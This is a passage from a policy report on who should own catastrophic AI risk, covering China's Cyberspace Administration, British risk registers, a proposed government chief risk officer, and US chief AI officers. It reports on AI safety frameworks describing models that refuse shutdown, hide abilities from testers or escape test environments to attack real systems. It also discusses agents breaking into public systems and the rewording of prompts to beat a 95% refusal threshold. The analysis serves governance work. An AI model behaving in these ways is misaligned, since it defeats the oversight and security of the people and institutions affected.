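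### A cleared unit in a civilian body

A government could get most of what security agencies offer without putting them in charge. It could give a civilian regulator a small unit of staff with security clearances, some on loan from the NSA and the weapons laboratories. The unit would read the intelligence, run the classified tests and be on call at night. The head of the regulator, who would also need a clearance, would make the decisions and answer for them in public. She could publish each decision with the reasons for it, keeping only the dangerous details in a classified annex.

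This arrangement best addresses the objection about self-interest, because the official who decides has no plans to use the model. It does less to reduce secrecy, since civilians can also keep things from the public, as the Commerce Department did in June. It also depends on the lending agencies' cooperation. If the NSA sent its weakest staff or held back intelligence, the regulator might not find out, so the law would need to give the unit a right to ask for what it needs.

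The regulator should also agree in advance when to hand over the lead. If the unit found that a foreign state was running a stolen copy of a model, the regulator could do little, and the security agencies would have to take over.

### Case A with a security owner

If Australia had made the Signals Directorate responsible for AI agents that break into public systems, OpenAI's warning could have gone to an operations centre with staff on duty at 2.42 a.m. instead of an inbox that somebody checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office might then have heard within hours, which would have saved nearly all of the nine days the news spent inside the government.

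The other 83 days are harder to assess. The Directorate might have noticed the intrusion in June if it had been watching the portal's traffic. But an analyst looking for foreign spies could easily have ignored a program collecting health statistics, or mistaken it for a human hacker and spent weeks searching for that person. The Directorate also would have had no authority over OpenAI's tests.

A US security agency responsible for loss of control would have been closer to OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 26 August, 15 days before it emailed Services Australia, unless the Act's exception for structured testing applied. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control has no such exception, but the bill only requires developers to answer the Energy Department's requests, so the department would have had to know what to ask for.

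If the NSA had received the report, it could have called the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, since the two agencies have shared intelligence for decades. That is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, which would not have required anyone in Washington to tell Australia. But the public might have learned much less, because an intelligence agency would have had far stronger grounds to refuse when a senator asked for the correspondence.

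## China's Cyberspace Administration as lead regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator for AI. It began as the office that policed the Chinese internet, and it also serves as the staff of a Communist Party commission. It can keep a chatbot off the market, which neither the American nor the British testing institute can do.

### One institution with two names

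The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the office that became the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in May 2011 to unify several agencies' efforts to control online content. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the office merged in 2014 with the staff of a new party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping. In 2018 the party turned the group into a permanent commission and placed the CAC directly under its Central Committee. The CAC now uses one name to issue rules and fines and another to run the commission's office. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*.

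The commission gives the CAC influence that an ordinary ministry lacks. Chinese ministries are equal in rank and can't give each other orders. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023) that the commission brings together the heads of all the important party and state bodies, with Xi as chair. Three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, also give the CAC a coordinating role. The CAC is therefore both a lead agency and the secretariat of a coordinating council.

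The CAC can act quickly. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a security review and stopped DiDi from registering new users. DigiChina doubts that the CAC had legal authority to do this. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft rule that would provide that authority. The review took more than a year, although the rules allowed at most three and a half months. It ended in a $1.2 billion fine, and the CAC kept the full decision secret.

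### From online content to AI

The CAC began regulating AI because it already regulated online content. Recommendation algorithms determine which posts people see, synthetic media can show politicians saying things they never said, and chatbots generate new text for millions of users. A content regulator had good reason to regulate each of these, so the CAC gradually became the main AI regulator without the government first having to decide who should regulate AI in general.

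Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* gives the dates of the first four sets of rules below. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the five bodies that issued the newest set, which covers chatbots that imitate human companions.

| Subject of the rules | In force | Bodies that signed with the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Industry, public security, market regulation |
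| Synthetic voices and faces | January 2023 | Industry, public security |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Industry, public security, planning, science, education, broadcasting |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2025 | Industry, public security, broadcasting |
| Human-like chatbots | July 2026 | Industry, public security, planning, market regulation |

The industry and public security ministries signed every time, so they seem to be the CAC's permanent partners. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, joined in 2023, when generative AI had become important to growth. The science ministry signed the 2023 rules but not the 2026 ones, perhaps because it had lost influence or because companion chatbots have little to do with research.

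The generative AI rules changed a good deal after the CAC published a draft on its own in April 2023. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. In July, seven bodies issued the final version, which required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted developers that don't offer their service to the public in China. The changes look like the result of bargaining with ministries that wanted a strong AI industry, though objections from companies and scholars may also have contributed.

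### Filing and testing

A provider needs approval if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The provider checks its training data and tests the model's answers against a technical standard, with its own staff or an outside assessor.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and puts its own questions to the model.
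4. The national CAC reviews the application and may ask for changes.
5. The CAC adds the approved service to a public list, and the provider displays its filing number.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. Providers also file details of their algorithms in a separate register, which dates from the 2022 rules.

The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC, wrote the test. Its 2024 requirements list 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern commercial wrongs and personal rights. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which testers draw at least 1,000. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Finally, it must answer nearly all of a set of harmless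 but sensitive questions, which discourages developers from making a model that refuses everything.

None of the 31 headings mentions biological weapons or loss of control. Some questions about weapons might come under terrorism or the general heading for illegal content, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can give a novice real help or how an agent behaves when it has tools.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in June 2026 that well-designed rules could leave companies free to compete, and used China as his example. According to Mint, he also said that China's testing requirements delayed some early launches and drove some companies out of generative AI.

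Enforcement has followed the same priorities. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, found that local penalties mainly concerned content and missing filings. Platforms guided by Shanghai's CAC office had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to the labelling rules and new sector-specific rules.

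### The other bodies

Several other bodies have a part of the work:

- The industry ministry writes technical standards and organises ethics reviews. A vice minister counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
- The science ministry funds research and helps decide which technologies may leave the country.
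- The public security ministry, which runs the police, investigates hacking and other crimes.
- The NDRC promotes AI across the economy and has taken a growing part in planning its regulation.
- TC260 turns broad policy into tests and standards.

The NDRC's role expanded in 2026. Its spokesperson promised faster work on an AI law, along with systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies (Tang, 2026, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*). On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, described safety standards covering a model's whole life and said developers must be open about incidents and vulnerabilities (Báo Mới, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*).

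The CAC's standards committee, TC260, has a claim to the same tasks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for the same three systems in almost the same words. Both bodies were repeating an instruction Xi gave in a speech in April 2025, and neither text specifies which of them will run the emergency system.

### Who owns catastrophic risk?

Chinese officials have written about catastrophic AI risk for several years, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024. That version already described a future AI that might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

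*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found other important changes in the revision. The revision warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggested keeping sensitive material out of training data. To address loss of control, it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. They point to the labelling rules, where some standards took effect within months of a first plan.

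The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The framework describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and attack real systems to get a better score. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk, but also makes innovation the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, called the framework a yardstick that regulators could hold companies to, although it isn't compulsory (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

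Binding law is much vaguer. Under an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state will improve AI ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but the amendment doesn't name an agency responsible for loss of control. The national emergency plan, which the government revised in early 2025, mentions AI alongside more familiar dangers such as epidemics and cyber attacks. The plan gives officials a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for preventing one.

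China has no close equivalent of the British testing institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities and research institutes and mainly represents them abroad. It can't require developers to hand over their models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation promoted by China would take over as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. The 2026 framework gives that organisation a leading place in its plans for cooperation, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that the association has closed.

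Stronger ownership is most likely to develop through rules on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and asks developers to get better at detecting and stopping an agent's improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Until officials finish it, it is unclear whether the CAC will test for escapes or merely require companies to have a procedure.

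In October, the commerce and science ministries separately proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban exports of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. Exporters of other frontier models would need a licence if, for example, the model had at least two trillion parameters or took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Companies must register covered exports while the ministries consider comments, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

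The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI "under human control" (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). An export ban keeps a dangerous model in China but does not make it safer there. The controls also protect valuable technology from foreign competitors, so safety is probably not their only purpose.

The CAC's ownership of ordinary content risks is therefore much more complete than its ownership of catastrophic ones:

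| Part of ownership | Prohibited content | Weapons and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Binding rules | Mostly guidance, shared with other bodies |
| Right to information | Filings before public launch | The same filings, plus reports of serious cyber incidents |
| Authority to act | Fines and orders to change or withdraw a service | The same powers over public services; unclear for internal tests |
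| Money and staff | National and provincial offices; budget unpublished | Experts in standards and cyber emergencies; budget unpublished |
| Who answers for failure | The CAC's leaders, to the party | Unclear, because several bodies have a part |

The CAC's accountability to the public is weak. DigiChina found no case in which anyone had sued the central CAC. A Harbin court ruled in 2019 that the local office wasn't an administrative body that people could sue, although Shanghai's office defended a lawsuit in 2020.

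### Does the party settle disputes?

This system may let a lead agency with a party commission behind it end turf conflicts quickly. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects and found that ministries and provinces of similar rank had to bargain until they agreed. Lieberthal and others later called this "fragmented authoritarianism". Disputes that officials couldn't resolve went up to leaders who had little time for them. The cyberspace commission gives officials a regular place to take such disputes. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* interpreted the 2018 upgrade as a way for the party to supervise the field despite power struggles lower down.

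A study by the French institute Ifri (2022) called the institutions of Chinese cyberspace governance a "noodle bowl". Government bodies have also competed over AI. In *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022), Sheehan described three different approaches within the government. The CAC wrote rules for online algorithms, a research institute under the industry ministry built tools for testing AI, and the science ministry worked on ethics. The CAC's approach became binding first. By August 2025 the industry ministry was leading a consultation on AI ethics reviews, a subject on which the science ministry had once been ahead.

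The generative AI rules support the first reading, since seven bodies agreed on them within three months of the draft. The delay to the general AI law counts against it. The State Council put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, and in November 2026 the NDRC was still promising to speed up the work. Ministries may have disagreed over who would enforce the law, but leaders may also have delayed it to avoid burdening Chinese companies while they were catching up with American ones.

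The other reading is that the CAC's content mission determines which risks it tests. The 31 headings are strong evidence for this, and Sheehan and Singer also conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. A forbidden political answer is easy to find and embarrassing for the official who approved the model, so mandate dilution would probably lead the CAC to focus on political content even without the propaganda connection. However, the CAC has also sponsored three increasingly detailed documents on loss of control, though it hasn't yet made addressing that risk a condition of approval.

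Both readings could be right, because a powerful lead agency may settle disputes quickly on the subjects it prioritizes and let others wait. The compulsory standard for agents will be a better test than another framework, because companies will have to spend money to meet it.

Outsiders can see only part of this process. Published rules show who signed and when, and comparing a draft with the final text shows what changed. They rarely show who objected, and a list of signatories can't show whether a ministry fought for its place or signed as a formality. By 2022, DigiChina had found no report of any meeting of the commission. CLAWS's *Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)* (2026), from an Indian military think tank, says that in a crisis the CAC would coordinate with intelligence and military units at the top of the party. That is plausible, but it is a foreign assessment rather than a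 participant's account.

### Case A: an agent in a Chinese portal

Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent breaks into a provincial health insurance portal during an internal test. TC260's framework describes almost exactly this danger, and Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September 2026 about models that escape a test and attack outside systems. So Chinese officials had at least named the risk, which the Australian government had not done when describing its agencies' remits.

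Reporting would be faster too, if someone noticed the intrusion. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must tell their provincial CAC office about a relatively large cyber incident within four hours of learning of it. In the Medicare case, a four-hour rule and quick escalation to the top of government could have saved about a week.

But the Medicare breach did so little damage that a Chinese official might have graded it too low for the rule to apply. It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report an intrusion into somebody else's network. If so, the rule could have prevented OpenAI's delay of weeks in disclosing the breach, but not the delay before the company noticed it.

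TC260 also has an emergency guide for generative AI services, with four levels of severity. According to Mondaq, incidents that need an immediate report include serious breaches of "core socialist values" and large data leaks, if they recur five times in a day, affect more than 10,000 users or may harm society. The guide is better suited to a chatbot that insults the Communist Party than to an agent that enters a single portal unnoticed.

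After the report, the police could investigate the hacking and the CAC could summon the company. The CAC would have less control over the test itself, because the generative AI rules exempt work that a company hasn't offered to the public. It would have even less control over a foreign developer, whose logs are abroad.

### Case B: a weapon and an open model

If a Chinese model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the CAC could refuse to approve it as a public chatbot, without needing a court order. But its reviewers would have to ask questions that revealed the danger. The pass mark for questions a model ought to refuse is 95%. If a model refused 95% of dangerous requests, a person who tried ten different wordings would still have about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming each attempt was independent. That pass mark may be too low for questions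 about pathogens, even if it is tolerable for less serious content.

The CAC would have much less control if the developer published the model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, because it couldn't recall downloaded copies. The draft export controls might stop publication abroad if the model were large or highly ranked. But the outright bans in Colville's summary cover cyber attacks and self-copying, not help with biology. The commerce ministry also plans to license some open-source exports automatically, and a smaller model with dangerous knowledge of biology could avoid the thresholds.

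The CAC would also need advice from people who understand pathogens. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 sets up a separate group to coordinate biosecurity, which includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the military. The law doesn't list the CAC as a core member, so someone would have to bring the CAC and this group together before the model's release date.

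## Risk registers and a government chief risk officer

In China, someone would have to bring the internet regulator and the biosecurity group together as a release date approached. The British government tries to avoid such last-minute coordination by listing the dangers the country might face and assigning each one to a department in advance. This kind of list is called a risk register, and it includes an assessment of each risk and usually a named owner.

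### How Britain assigns its risks

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which is secret, covers the most serious risks to the country and its interests abroad. The National Risk Register is its public version. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), each risk is the responsibility of a lead government department, normally the one that deals with the subject every day, such as the health department for pandemics. That department has to assess the risk and make sure that plans for response and recovery exist. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, review the assessments.

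*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) describes the scoring, which works roughly like this:

1. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible.
2. It estimates the chance of that scenario happening within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster.
3. It converts the chance into a score. Anything below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5.
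4. It rates the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). There are seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and the most severe consequences determine the rating.

The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with 95 entries, 8 of them variants linked to other risks. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

### Floods and less familiar dangers

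This method works well for floods. If river records suggest a 1% chance each year of a flood of a certain size, the chance of at least one in five years is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), which scores 3. Engineers can map which streets would be under water, and planners have a specific scenario of a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecoms for several weeks. A council can work out how many beds and pumps it would need.

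Nobody has comparable records for loss of control. If one expert put the chance of a serious case within five years at 0.1% and another at 10%, their scores would be 1 and 4, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. Loss of control would presumably be assessed over five years, because it isn't a deliberate attack by a person. But attacks are assessed over two years because they change quickly, and so does AI. At the AI Security Institute's estimated rate of one doubling every four months, AI's cyber capabilities would grow 64-fold in two years.

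A single scenario can also prepare a government for the wrong event. Britain already ranked a pandemic among its top-tier risks before 2020, but planners had based the worst case on influenza. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, a peer recalled official advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023); about 211,000 had died by then. Planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government is also reviewing its method so that a risk can have several scenarios, with changes due from 2027.

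The government already uses several scenarios in some of its work on AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers a set to plan against, though it isn't a statement of policy. Several scenarios would also suit loss of control better than one, because a fast escape and a slow decline in supervision need different preparations. Preparing for several would take more work, though, and a department could still prepare only for the one it found easiest.

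Defenders of the register have a good reply to some of this criticism. The government plans for consequences that many risks share, such as power cuts and overloaded hospitals, so it doesn't need to predict every cause. If an AI agent shut down part of the electricity grid, the plans for a power cut would be useful whatever the cause. But those plans take effect only after the power fails, and they don't make anyone responsible for checking how a developer contains its agents.

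### AI on the registers

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023, when the government described its risks as both chronic and acute. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, while a chronic risk does damage gradually over years. The register left chronic risks to a separate process, which the government was still setting up. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and asked for a committee of senior ministers to track it.

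That process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 long-term risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the effects of AI. The analysts judged that probability scores were poorly suited to such risks, so they reviewed evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might make emergencies worse. This is a sensible way to study AI's effect on jobs or public trust. But the analysis is a planning aid, and the government warns that the remedies it lists may not be current policy.

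In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not promise that it would, but said that the science and technology department, DSIT, had its own AI risk register, which did include them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Jones, by now a senior minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament in July. It added seven risks. According to Defence Online (2026), they include interference in elections and a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024. The additions the government announced did not include loss of control, and the official guide still treats AI as a chronic risk. However, the owner of every acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse.

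| Document | What it covers | Is it public? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment | Acute risks at home and abroad | No | A lead department for each risk |
| National Risk Register | The same risks, without the most sensitive details | Yes | The same departments |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | 26 long-term risks, including AI | Yes | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science compile it |
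| DSIT's AI risk register | All AI risks to the UK, including loss of control | Promised from spring 2024 | DSIT's Central AI Risk Function |

The last row is the most important for loss of control and the hardest to check. In 2024 an MP asked how many risks DSIT's register contained. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the government gave no number but said publication would begin that spring. Jarvis did not mention a published version when answering two years later. The 2024 answer also distinguished the Central AI Risk Function, which owns the register, from the "risk owning departments" that share the work of reducing each risk. Neither answer named the department that owns loss of control. The government has since moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which could change who looks after the register.

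Treating AI as a purely chronic risk is also questionable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July 2026, which is much more like an acute event than a gradual one. The government could keep AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis and add a specific AI emergency to the main register, just as terrorism appears in both. Officials may lack the data to score such an emergency, but they have no better data on "disease X", a disease that doesn't exist yet and already has an entry.

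### What a register entry requires

When a risk is added to the main register, the lead department commits to assessing it, keeping the assessment up to date and planning for the scenario. The government sets these expectations for itself, whereas the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergencies, mostly puts planning duties on local bodies such as councils, police forces and fire services. Adding a risk to the register does not create new duties for companies whose products appear in the scenario, or give the lead department new powers over them or extra money.

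Of the five parts of ownership, an entry therefore supplies a mandate and, in principle, somebody who must answer for failure. If loss of control had a public entry with a named department, an MP would know which minister to question. DSIT's register might do the same inside government, but outsiders can't tell.

The Cabinet Office promised new expectations for lead departments in autumn 2026. After a trial in December 2025, it is also setting up independent panels to examine plans for crises that would affect the whole country. Officials already assess 23 of the country's capabilities against what the worst-case scenarios would demand. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team tried to find weaknesses in that internal assessment. These tests make the register much more than a list, although they mainly concern how well the government would respond to a disaster.

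### Someone to check the owners

A government chief risk officer is a senior official who oversees and challenges how all departments handle risk, but does not run the response. The idea comes from companies, which often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". In a bank, the first line is the traders and lenders, who take risks and have to manage them. The second is a risk department, headed by the chief risk officer, which sets limits for them and questions their judgement. The third is the auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs.

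In government, the lead departments would be the first line and an audit body independent of ministers would be the third. A lead official like Jay Clayton coordinates action on one subject, whereas the chief risk officer would review every risk without managing any of them. Her role would also differ from that of a chief AI officer, who is responsible for an agency's own use of AI.

Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther proposed a government chief risk officer for Britain in *Future Proof* (2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. They wanted the government to adopt the three lines model of risk management and give the officer a supporting office. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks also called for a government chief risk officer, who would head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The committee found the existing system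 "deficient and too inflexible to provide the protection the nation needs", according to Research Professional News' *Lords committee says UK should become better at anticipating*.

The argument for a government chief risk officer is that departments can't be trusted to assess their own plans. A department that admits its plan is weak invites criticism and may have to pay for a better one out of its own budget. It may also fail to see a gap between its work and another department's. An outsider who reads all the plans together is more likely to notice both the weak plans and the gaps.

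### What the government did instead

Ministers created a ministerial sub-committee and a Head of Resilience with a directorate in the Cabinet Office. They also promised to strengthen the lead department model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). In undated evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the chief risk officer it had asked for still did not exist. The witness wanted someone outside the department to oversee the owner of a risk such as a new pathogen, and independent experts to scrutinise both.

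After the Covid-19 pandemic, the government also made the Cabinet Office a co-owner of catastrophic risks. The UK government's update for the Covid-19 Inquiry describes how the Cabinet Office and the lead departments renewed their arrangements for each risk. Co-ownership should help when a crisis hits several departments at once. But it puts the Cabinet Office in both the first and second lines of defence, and an official who helped write a pandemic plan is badly placed to tell the prime minister that it won't work.

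Another merger, in 2025, had a similar drawback. The government combined the resilience directorate with the unit that runs COBR, its emergency meetings. Planners can now learn directly from crises, but crises can also take them away from planning. Over the following year the combined directorate supported the response to heatwaves, three severe storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and the conflict in the Middle East. Planners could easily neglect an AI risk that has not yet caused an emergency, for the same reasons that staff drift towards measurable work.

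Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, rejected bigger changes in July 2026. According to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), she argued that a separate emergency organisation would have to deal with "absolutely everything" without specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, added that people would come to see resilience as a separate task instead of part of their own work. Both are strong arguments against taking risks away from departments but weak ones against a chief risk officer, who would leave each risk with its department and ask questions about it.

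The House of Lords committee that heard them was not persuaded, and its report of 16 November recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a chief resilience officer at permanent secretary level, the top rank of the civil service (*UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026)). The committee thought the current arrangements lacked "seniority" and wanted the minister in place within six months, according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*. The Cabinet Office said it would review the recommendations.

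The chief risk officer's seniority matters because the heads of departments are also permanent secretaries, and a junior official would struggle to overrule or embarrass them. But if the officer spends her time helping the minister prepare the country, she will be another risk owner, and the government would still need someone to check her work.

### The American assessment

The United States has tried something closer to a register of extreme risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence law, covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these risks within a year and then every ten years. It also called for a strategy to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

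RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the Department of Homeland Security, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis and colleagues, covered six hazards: AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. It found overall risk likely to rise over the next decade. It warned that AI could destabilise economies and infrastructure, make other catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war more likely, and perhaps leave people without control over their own future. It also stressed how uncertain all of this was.

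Treating AI as something that worsens other risks is helpful because it gives the owners of those risks a reason to pay attention to AI. The British government now asks its own risk owners to do the same. But a ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI, though it may suit supervolcanoes, whose risk barely changes between reports. The assessment came out before any of the models involved in the incidents of 2026 were released.

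The Act requires Homeland Security and FEMA to produce the report and the strategy. It doesn't make either of them responsible for preventing loss of control or give them authority over developers. No American official has the job of checking whether other agencies acted on the findings.

### Paperwork without power

Critics can fairly say that registers and overseers produce documents without reducing the risk. A department can meet a register's requirements by filling in the form. A chief risk officer can point out that a plan is poor but can't rewrite it, fund it or dismiss the person in charge. Covid-19 is the strongest evidence for this view. A pandemic had a top-tier entry in the register, a lead department and a plan, yet the government accepts that it was not as prepared as it should have been.

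An overseer might still have made a difference. The pandemic plan's main flaw was an assumption about influenza, and the second line of defence exists to question assumptions. But an overseer might have shared the assumption, as the experts who reviewed the plan apparently did.

An overseer's value depends on whether departments fix the problems she finds. Suppose 20 departmental plans each have a serious gap, and she finds half of them. If departments fix half of the gaps she finds, 15 plans still have one. If they fix 90%, 11 do. The figures are invented, but they show that the power to make departments respond can matter as much as skill in finding problems.

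Britain's Climate Change Committee is an independent body that reports to Parliament on the country's progress in cutting emissions. It cannot give the government orders, but the law requires the government to reply to it. In a 2023 debate, a peer asked whether ministers had considered a similar body for resilience (Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023)). The committee is an encouraging model, but climate law also sets binding limits on emissions. The High Court ruled government climate plans unlawful in 2022 and 2024 because ministers had not met their duties under that law. There is no equivalent limit for AI risk, so a chief risk officer would have to argue about what counts as adequate before she could show that a department had fallen short.

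To do more than comment, the officer would need the right to see any department's plans and test results, take disagreements directly to the prime minister, and report to Parliament. The secret parts of her reports should go to a committee that is allowed to hear them. Departments should have to reply to her by a fixed date. She would not be able to command anyone, and the owner of each risk would remain fully responsible for it.

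### Case B on the register

Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a new model and finds that it gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

Without a chief risk officer, the institute tells DSIT, which updates its AI risk register. The National Risk Register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and another for pandemics. The Home Office, which leads on terrorism, might raise its estimate of the chance of a biological attack within two years by 60%, from 0.5% to 0.8%, but the likelihood score would stay at 2 because it covers everything between 0.2% and 1%. The health department checks its stocks of medicine. Each department has done what the register requires, but it is possible that nobody has asked the developer to delay the release, because the register's scenarios start with an attack,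 not a product launch.

A chief risk officer with a right to see test results could ask on the first day who is talking to the developer. If DSIT and the Home Office each thought the other was, she could take the matter to the prime minister that evening. She would be even more useful a year earlier, when she could compare the risk register entries, see that none covered the weeks before a release, and make the departments agree who would act. This would take little more than a few meetings and would give case B a clear mandate and a person to answer for it.

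Neither the chief risk officer nor any minister could stop the release, so the prime minister could only ask the company to wait. If the company refused, the officer could tell Parliament that the government had known of the danger for three weeks but had no legal power to act.

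## Chief AI officers and the difference between AI use and AI risk

While Britain debates whether to have a chief risk officer, every American federal agency must already have a chief AI officer. The titles sound similar, but a chief AI officer is responsible only for how her own agency uses AI. She might check that software for sorting benefit claims works properly, or help the agency's lawyers start using a chatbot. Her job doesn't include assessing whether a company's model could endanger the public. People easily confuse the two responsibilities because officials describe both as managing AI risk.

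### What the officers are for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the post of chief AI officer across the government. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies 60 days to name an officer. According to OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the order made the officers responsible for coordinating their agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing "risks from the use of AI".

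The 2024 memo listed 21 duties, of which ten concerned coordination, four innovation and seven risk. One duty was to advocate the benefits of AI to the public. The duty closest to outside risks was to share relevant information with colleagues working on AI policy. A footnote said that the memo "governs only agencies' own use of AI".

A different part of the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but he kept the chief AI officers.

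That April, his administration replaced the 2024 memo with the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo gives the officers ten duties, and none clearly replaces the earlier duty to share information with policymakers. A White House fact sheet, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The memo doesn't cover the regulation of AI outside government. For that, OMB refers agencies to guidance from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

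The officers of the largest agencies also sit on a council, which OMB chairs. It coordinates how agencies develop and use AI, shares templates and examples, and will close in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for making the council the main place for agencies to coordinate on AI adoption, according to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*. Neither document assigns the council to coordinate the response to a dangerous model.

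### High-impact uses

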